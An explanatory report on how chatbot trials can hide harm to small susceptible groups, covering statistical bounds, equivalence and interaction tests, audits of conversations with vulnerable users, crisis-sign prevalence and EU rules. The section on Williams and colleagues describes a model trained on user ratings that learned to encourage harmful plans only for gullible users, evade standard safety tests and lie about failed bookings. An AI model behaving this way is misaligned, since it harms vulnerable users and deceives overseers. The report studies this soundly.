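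The benefit for older people is less certain. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* analysed side-effect reports the FDA received between 2017 and 2023. Reports of suicidality were much more likely for children than for adults aged 25 to 64, but there was no clear difference between the elderly and those adults. The data include only cases that somebody chose to report and have no untreated comparison group, so they can't establish whether older people benefit. But a doctor who knew only the average effect across all ages could miss the risk to a fifteen-year-old.

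### What equal harm rates leave open

Researchers may not know which groups to compare. Suppose 10% of people become distressed in each arm of a trial. Both of these invented populations would produce that result:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed with or without the chatbot | 10% | 0% |
| Distressed only with the chatbot | 0% | 10% |
| Distressed only without the chatbot | 0% | 10% |
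| Not distressed either way | 90% | 80% |

The chatbot harms nobody in population A and one person in ten in population B. Each participant is in only one arm, so even a very large trial couldn't tell the two populations apart using the outcome rates in each arm.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the tightest limits that such a trial can place on the share of people a treatment harms. Everyone whom the chatbot harms becomes distressed when using it, so their share can't exceed p₁. They would all have been fine without it, so their share can't exceed 1 − p₀ either. For the lower limit, the people who become distressed with the chatbot are those whom it harms and those who would have been distressed anyway. The second group is at most p₀, which leaves at least p₁ − p₀ for the first. A share also can't be negative, so:

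max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

(Kallus codes 1 as the good outcome, so the formula here is the same result with the coding reversed.) With 10% distressed in each arm, the share harmed is anywhere from 0% to 10%. If how people felt with the chatbot were unrelated to how they would have felt without it, the share would be 10% × 90% = 9%. The true figure is probably lower, because people who are prone to distress tend to be distressed either way, but the trial can't confirm that assumption.

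The limits are equal when a harm never occurs without the chatbot. If p₀ is zero and 1% of users take a dangerous dose that only the chatbot suggested, the chatbot harmed exactly 1% of users. Researchers can therefore learn more from harms that have only one possible source than from general measures such as distress.

Information about participants can also narrow the range. Suppose half of them live alone. The chatbot raises the rate of distress from 10% to 16% among these people and lowers it from 10% to 4% among the rest. The overall rate is still 10% in both arms, but the chatbot must have harmed at least 6% of those who live alone, or 3% of everyone. The range is now 3% to 10%. All these limits assume the researchers know the rates exactly, so a real trial would have to add a margin for sampling error.

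### How much harm a narrow interval allows

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the confidence interval for the average difference in emotional health between people with friendly and distant chatbots ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If friendliness harmed a share s of people by h standard deviations each and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by s × h. The interval therefore allows any of these:

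| Share of people harmed | Largest harm to each, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 1% | 5 |

A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to a level of emotional health below that of about 84% of people. About 800 participants had a friendly chatbot and about 800 had a distant one, so 5% is about 40 people in each group. If the researchers had known who those people were, 40 per group would have been more than enough, because detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes only about 16 per group.

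The interval doesn't suggest that such a group exists, only that the average can't rule it out.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose "wanting" and "liking" moved apart. They estimated a trend for each participant in how engaging and likeable the chatbot seemed, and another in how sad the participant felt when the week's conversations ended. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

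| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation, but this figure isn't evidence of a distinct group of people who are becoming dependent. Liking fell for 41.1% of people and wanting rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% (0.411 × 0.682) would have shown both by chance. The actual figure is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together.

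Sorting people by direction alone also treats someone whose liking fell by half a point over the month the same as someone whose liking fell by 30 points. The statistical model adds to this problem by pulling uncertain individual trends towards the average. Because average sadness rose, a participant with no clear trend of their own would usually count as wanting the chatbot more. Counting only changes above some minimum size would be more informative, and the supplement by Kirk and colleagues does include checks on the size of the trends.

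Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, because chance sorts people into the wrong cell on both sides. The researchers report these as the number needed to harm, meaning how many people must use one kind of chatbot instead of the other for one additional person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (rate with exposure − rate without it)

| Comparison | Number needed to harm | One-sided p-value |
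|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbots and distant ones | 23 | 0.025 |
| Emotional conversations and political ones | 23 | 0.015 |
| Friendly and emotional, and distant and political | 11 | 0.002 |

A figure of 23 corresponds to a difference of 4.3 percentage points. With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with friendly chatbots and 21% of people with distant ones showed the pattern. For the combined comparison, the rates were roughly 27% and 18%.

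The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a higher rate. That is defensible when the worry is harm, but it halves the p-value when the result goes in the predicted direction. In two-sided tests the three values would be about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.004, so the result for friendliness alone is borderline. A rough calculation puts its 95% interval between 0 and 8.7 points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 to infinity. For the combined comparison the range is about 7 to 35, so that result is much stronger.

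Even if the difference is real, it may come from a slight change in many people rather than a serious change in a few. On average, people found the friendly chatbots slightly less engaging with each session and the distant ones slightly more engaging. A shift this small is enough to turn many nearly flat trends from rising to falling.

The number needed to harm is also a net figure, like any average effect. With rates of 21% and 25%, Kallus's limits put the share of people in whom friendliness caused the pattern between 4% and 25%. The number also doesn't measure how bad the harm is. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites a meta-analysis of antidepressants in children, which found one additional child with suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt for every 143 treated, and one who benefited for every 8. That harm is much graver than one additional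 adult in 23 liking a chatbot slightly less and missing it slightly more.

### No significant difference and no difference

Researchers often describe a result that is not statistically significant as "no effect", which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls a fundamental misinterpretation. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

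An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is negligible. In the version Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.1 standard deviations. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall of 0.1 or more and another to reject a rise of 0.1 or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, researchers conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Requiring the 95% interval to lie within that range is stricter.

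Suppose two trials each find a difference of exactly zero, one with 20 people in each arm and the other with 2,000. Neither result is statistically significant. But the small trial's 95% interval runs from −0.62 to 0.62 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a large effect. The large trial's interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06, which rules out all but very small effects.

By this standard, the friendly and distant chatbots in the British trial had equivalent average effects on emotional health, but this result applies only to the average. An interval widens with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so the interval for a group making up 5% of participants would be √20, or about 4.5, times as wide. It would run from about −0.22 to 0.22, which is too wide to show equivalence for that group.

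Two chatbot trials tested whether more vulnerable users were affected differently and found no significant difference. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) divided its chatbot group by loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable users did not report significantly larger effects on their social lives (p = 0.40). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the wellness app Flourish, found that the app's effects did not vary significantly with demographics or initial mental health after a correction for multiple tests, which also makes real differences harder to detect.

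These results are mildly reassuring, because a very large difference would probably have shown up. To draw a stronger conclusion, the researchers would have to state how large a difference would matter and show that their intervals exclude it. The companion trial also relied on participants' own sense of how a daily task had affected them, and someone who is slowly withdrawing from friends may not notice.

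### Tests for uneven effects

The standard way to ask whether an effect differs between groups is an interaction test. Researchers fit an equation such as:

outcome = a + b × chatbot + c × lonely + d × chatbot × lonely + error

"Chatbot" and "lonely" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The chatbot's effect is b for people who are not lonely and b + d for people who are, so d is the difference between the two effects.

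A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare whether each effect is statistically significant. Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 3 points among lonely people and by 1 point among others, each with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Only the effect on lonely people is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the trial is not enough to conclude that the chatbot harms lonely people more.

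Zhao and colleagues used interaction tests to examine who benefits most from giving up AI. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021), while daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference (p = 0.965). The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. People who signed up early may also differ in other ways, since account age was not randomly assigned. Still, a company that looked for susceptible users only among the heaviest daily users could miss them.

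Interaction tests, which check whether an effect differs between groups, need large samples. When two groups are the same size, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is twice the margin on the average effect. Detecting a difference between the groups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Researchers can estimate quantile effects without naming a group in advance. They compare the two arms at the same rank, for example the 5th percentile of well-being with the chatbot and the 5th percentile without it. If the chatbot lowers well-being by one standard deviation in the 5% of people who were already worst off, the mean falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, but the 2.5th percentile falls by a full standard deviation. If the 5% who are harmed are instead spread across all levels of well-being, the 5th percentile falls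 by about 0.10, but estimates of it are about twice as uncertain as estimates of the mean, so the method loses its advantage. If some people get worse while others improve and take their former places, as in population B, every quantile effect is zero.

Researchers can learn more about individuals by measuring each person many times. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some, lower for others and little or no change for the rest. A chatbot trial could test cause and effect by randomly assigning each person some weeks with a friendly chatbot and some with a distant one. Comparing a person's friendly and distant weeks would show whether friendliness tends to help or harm them. This could work for mood after a conversation, but not for dependency that builds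 up over months, because the effect of a friendly week would carry over into the next one.

### False alarms in the search for subgroups

MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness lessons, shows how hard it is to interpret an apparent harm to a subgroup. Researchers randomly assigned 84 schools with 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, either to teach mindfulness or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. On average, the lessons had no effect on pupils' mental health. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) then used a statistical model to sort pupils into low and high risk of mental health problems.

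A year later, high-risk pupils who had taken the lessons scored 1.47 points worse on a depression scale than high-risk pupils who had not (confidence interval 0.37 to 2.57). That is about 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers call too small to matter clinically. A test of whether the lessons affected the two risk groups differently gave an interaction p-value of 0.023. The researchers suggest that lessons like these may draw attention to upsetting thoughts without giving pupils enough help to cope with them.

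The apparent harm behind this average of zero may be due to chance. Montero-Marin and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number, and they concede that they found no more significant results than chance alone would produce. *Adolescents' trajectories of mental health in the MYRIAD trial* instead grouped pupils by how their symptoms changed over time. After adjustment for risk, age, school climate and other factors, the lessons were not associated with any particular course of symptoms.

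Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the small negative effects at one year had disappeared by the second. In the larger of the two sets of schools, pupils who had taken the lessons had slightly better well-being, although only about 42% of those pupils took part in the follow-up. These results are averages over all pupils, so they don't show whether the high-risk pupils had recovered.

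The evidence of harm is therefore weak. It still counts against giving the lessons to every pupil, because the average benefit was close to zero and a school would lose little by waiting. If the lessons had clearly helped most pupils, the same evidence would justify a new trial with high-risk pupils, but not withdrawing the lessons.

### How far the argument goes

In political persuasion, there is good reason to expect effects to vary less between people than the argument allows for. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that when people with different politics and backgrounds receive the same information, they generally change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. If so, opposite effects rarely cancel out, and a message with no average effect probably has little effect on most people.

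But the same change of opinion can harm some people far more than others. If a chatbot lowers everyone's confidence in daily medication by 5 points, most people lose nothing, while someone with epilepsy who stops taking their tablets could die. Coppock's evidence is also about opinions, and it may not extend to attachment or distress.

Another objection is that any trial, even of a leaflet or a crossword, could hide harm to a small group, yet newspapers aren't expected to test their crosswords on vulnerable readers. The mere possibility of harm is indeed not enough to justify a special trial. There must also be a specific reason to suspect harm, such as case reports or a plausible way in which the system could affect some people differently. Kirk and colleagues give one such reason, citing reports of mental health crises among chatbot users.

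A narrow interval also limits how large the total harm could be, though it doesn't identify who is harmed. In the British trial, a loss of one standard deviation in 20% of people would fit within the interval only if friendliness improved emotional health in the other 80% by at least 0.19 standard deviations. Nothing else in the trial suggests a benefit that large, so friendliness is unlikely to cause widespread severe harm over a month of short daily chats. But the same loss in 5% of people would fit within the interval even if nobody else benefited.

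## Who is more susceptible and how they can be protected

Susceptibility depends on the person, the system and the situation together, so it is hard for researchers to identify the people a chatbot is most likely to harm and test it directly on them. A recently widowed man may be no easier than anyone else to talk into a risky investment, but he may find it very hard to stop talking to a companion chatbot that imitates affection, though he may lose interest in the same chatbot a year later.

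Two results from the four-week ChatGPT trial fit this view. Fang and colleagues found that people who were already fairly dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent. The voices were assigned at random, so this difference concerns the match between person and system. Both results come from a long series of comparisons, though, so other researchers would need to repeat them.

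### Evidence on particular groups

**Prior beliefs (only the chatbots were randomised).** Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, analysed data from 336 Americans who talked to a chatbot that argued for more defence spending, one that argued for less, or a neutral one. They report that a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for less (12 of 35) reacted against it and wanted to spend more afterwards. But 9 of 35 conservatives also wanted to spend more after talking to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

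Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot that argued for more spending raised the share of people who moved towards more spending by 23 percentage points among conservatives and 24 among liberals. The chatbot that argued for less spending seemed to have a larger effect on liberals (22 points, against 6 for conservatives), but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

**Loneliness and attachment (correlational).** In the ChatGPT trial, people who form strong attachments to others ended the month lonelier than people who started equally lonely but form weaker attachments. They might have become lonelier without a chatbot too. People who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT.

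**Age (correlational).** Older adults in the trial ended up slightly more dependent. The available figures for teenagers mostly describe use. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures help show how many young people are exposed, but not whether a given conversation affects them more than it would an adult.

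**Financial distress (little direct evidence).** The finance experiments described earlier used hypothetical balances and small bonuses, so they can't show how someone behind on the rent would respond to the same advice.

**Psychosis, mania and suicidal crisis (case reports and simulations).** Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Some of these deaths might have happened without a chatbot, but they are still worth investigating because case reports come with chat logs, which can show whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion or failed to suggest help.

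People at risk are hard to identify. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist had not known how ill she was. A study that relied on any of them to identify vulnerable participants would have missed her.

### A model that learned whom to mislead

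A chatbot can also treat susceptible people differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how ordinary training could produce this. They had a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which had already been through safety training, advise simulated people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. A language model played those people and gave each reply a thumbs up or down. They then trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely, and repeated the process.

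Most of the simulated people rewarded sound advice. The rest had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when this second group made up only 2% of the simulated people, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training for ratings favours a model that can tell which people prefer sound advice and which prefer encouragement, and replies accordingly. Suppose that 98 of 100 people give a thumbs up only to sound advice, and the other 2 only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, while one that gives each person the kind of reply they prefer gets all 100.

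The model's average behaviour would still look acceptable. If it gave harmful replies to all of the easily influenced 2% of users and to nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two bad ones, and about one such sample in eight would contain none. Standard tests of flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the model scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

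Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In another setting, filtering kept a booking assistant from learning to lie about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

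The study involved no real people, so it shows that targeting can develop, but not that any company's chatbot does it. Chatbots also don't receive a written description of a real user's character. But Williams and colleagues report that the model didn't need an explicit statement that someone was gullible, and a chatbot with a memory can gather a lot of information about its users.

### Audits of conversations with vulnerable users

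An auditor can find such targeting only by comparing how a chatbot treats vulnerable users with how it treats others. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played people prone to depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each simulated user wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

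Among simulated users with mental health conditions, chatbots scored worst with those who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They generally behaved better with mentally healthy users who wanted the same things. Their behavior also depended on what the user wanted. For example, conversations with OCD users were more concerning when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan.

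Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that the danger often comes from replies that would normally be supportive. Agreement may comfort someone after a bad day at work, but it can strengthen a delusion in someone who sees hidden messages in car number plates. Scores also worsened as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would miss much of the problem. Replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one improved the next five exchanges by only about 0.4 points.

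The scores are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how often real users get such replies, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the safeguards that companies add to their apps, and several of those models are now old. Digital Trends reports that newer OpenAI models reinforced delusions less in independent research.

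The ranking of chatbots is less certain than the paper suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02 against 3.02 for GPT-5 (lower is better), but it had also simulated the users, and another Claude model was the judge. When GPT-5 filled both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that bias in these roles did not explain Claude's lead, but they compared this new score with the other chatbots' old ones. A fair check would rescore all nine chatbots in the same way.

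*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 47,000 turns from real conversations with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and a research chatbot built on GPT-4.1. It sorts users' messages into five types, such as expressing distress or asking for help, and chatbots' replies into seven, then estimates how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply. When users expressed inner distress, the GPT-4.1 chatbot was 25 to 30 percentage points more likely than the companion apps to offer advice or practical help. Over four weeks, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

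GPT-4.1 also seemed to ask fewer questions of people who were more depressed, anxious and lonely, though Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Nobody measured whether users were worse off as a result. The Replika and Character.AI users chose which conversations to donate and may have left out the most disturbing ones. The automated labels also missed about two thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred someone elsewhere, so the figures for these replies are too low.

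### How many users show signs of crisis

The best-known estimates of how many people are at risk come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
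| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates hadn't changed, the last two figures would each be about 1.35 million. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows could count some people more than once.

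Detection errors matter a lot when a problem is this rare. Suppose 0.1% of users, or 1,000 in every million, are in crisis. A detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The measured rate would be 0.13%, and 38% of the people flagged would not be in crisis. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

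The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone may mention suicide because the chatbot made things worse, because they had no one else to talk to at 3 a.m., or because the chatbot had just persuaded them to call a friend. Weekly figures understate how many people are affected over a year, since different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

### Testing a product without endangering people

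Vulnerable people whom a study screens out can still download the product the next day. There are several ways to learn how it affects them:

| Approach | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk exposure with clinical support | How a mild difference, such as a warmer manner, affects vulnerable people | The chatbot's worst behaviour |
| Trials of protective features | Whether a safeguard helps | Whether the product causes harm in the first place |
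| Observation of existing users | Rare, serious and slow harms | What would have happened without the chatbot |
| Simulation | How a chatbot behaves in dangerous conversations | How people respond |
| Staged release with monitoring | Effects of the real product on large numbers of people | Harms that the monitoring can't detect |

It makes sense to start with simulation, so that researchers can rule out a dangerous version of the system before anyone uses it. They could then recruit people with mild depression through a clinic, give them short sessions with a version that passed, and have a clinician check on them. Most people with a mental illness can decide for themselves whether to take part, so excluding them all is hard to justify when the risk is low. But researchers may learn little about a riskier version by studying one safe enough for this study.

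Trials of protective features are easier to justify because they can offer participants extra protection, but they still need a comparison group. The Korea Times reports OpenAI's finding that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or left within five minutes. The reminder's effect is unclear without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could measure it by showing the reminder ten minutes later to a random half of users.

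Auditors can test some safeguards without involving teenagers. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT for Teens and used them to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts to parents arrived late or not at all, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked to parents' accounts long enough for the controls to activate, and that none had produced a timely alert. The test included too few accounts to estimate a failure rate, but even a few failures matter because parents rely on the alerts.

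Staged release can detect much smaller effects than any laboratory trial. Suppose a company gives a new version to 10 million randomly chosen users a month before another 10 million. If 0.15% of each group, or 15,000 people, would normally show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the company could reliably detect an increase of about 500. It would also have to look at individual conversations, because a warmer chatbot might lead more people to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had. The users who get the new version first bear the risk, so the company should tell them and decide in advance when to withdraw it.

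### Averages and the worst-affected group

Once the results are in, a company has to decide which version to release. Here are two invented chatbots, with their effects on well-being in points:

| Version | Effect on 95% of users | Effect on a susceptible 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | −8 | +1.0 |
| B | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

A has the better average outcome, but B is better for the worst-affected group. Most people would probably prefer B, because it spares the 5% a serious harm while the others give up little. The case for B would be weaker if A saved lives among the other 95%.

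The worst-group rule is also prone to false alarms because it tests many groups. If a company checks 20 groups of equal size and the chatbot affects none of them, the worst result will still be almost two standard errors below zero on average. A workable compromise is to name in advance a few groups for which there is a specific reason for concern, and set a limit on the harm to each. The company can then choose the version with the highest average benefit among those that stay within the limits.

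Another option is to give susceptible people a different version of the system. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, switches on automatically when the system estimates that a user is under 18. This protects some people without restricting everyone, but the estimates will sometimes be wrong, and the system has to collect information about who is vulnerable. Collecting it is dangerous because, as the study by Williams and colleagues shows, a model that can recognize an easily influenced person can use that information against them if its training rewards this.

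### Legal and company rules

The EU's AI Act has two relevant bans. One, Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example in *Prohibited practices*.

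Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if the system uses no manipulative technique. The ban applies only if this distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't define "vulnerabilities", and *The AI Act explained*, by the Dutch law firm Holla, recommends a broad reading that includes emotional susceptibility. But the vulnerability must come from one of the listed causes, so a lonely 35-year-old might not be protected, although a lonely 80-year-old might be because of age.

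Under both bans, significant harm to one person can be enough. A company therefore can't defend itself just with a trial showing that its chatbot has no effect on average, although the trial could help it argue that harm was unlikely. Both bans remain in force. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments of July 2026 rolled back nothing that already applied and added two bans on sexual imagery, which take effect in December.

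Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the usual test is how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. Article 5(3) sets a different test when a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The test is then the effect on the average member of that group. A companion app that sells upgrades by claiming to be in pain might not sway the average adult but still be unfair to children. The directive concerns economic decisions such as purchases, so it offers less protection to someone who neglects their friends for a free chatbot.

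Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, DeepMind added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm on a large scale would be expected as a result. Experiments like the nine by Akbulut and colleagues provide evidence about how close a model is to this level.

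This threshold suits the risk that someone uses a model to manipulate a whole population. It could miss a chatbot that seriously harms a few people and leaves most unaffected, because the average result across paid volunteers could stay well below it. DeepMind could use the same experiments to look for that harm if it recruited enough people from groups specified in advance and reported their results separately.
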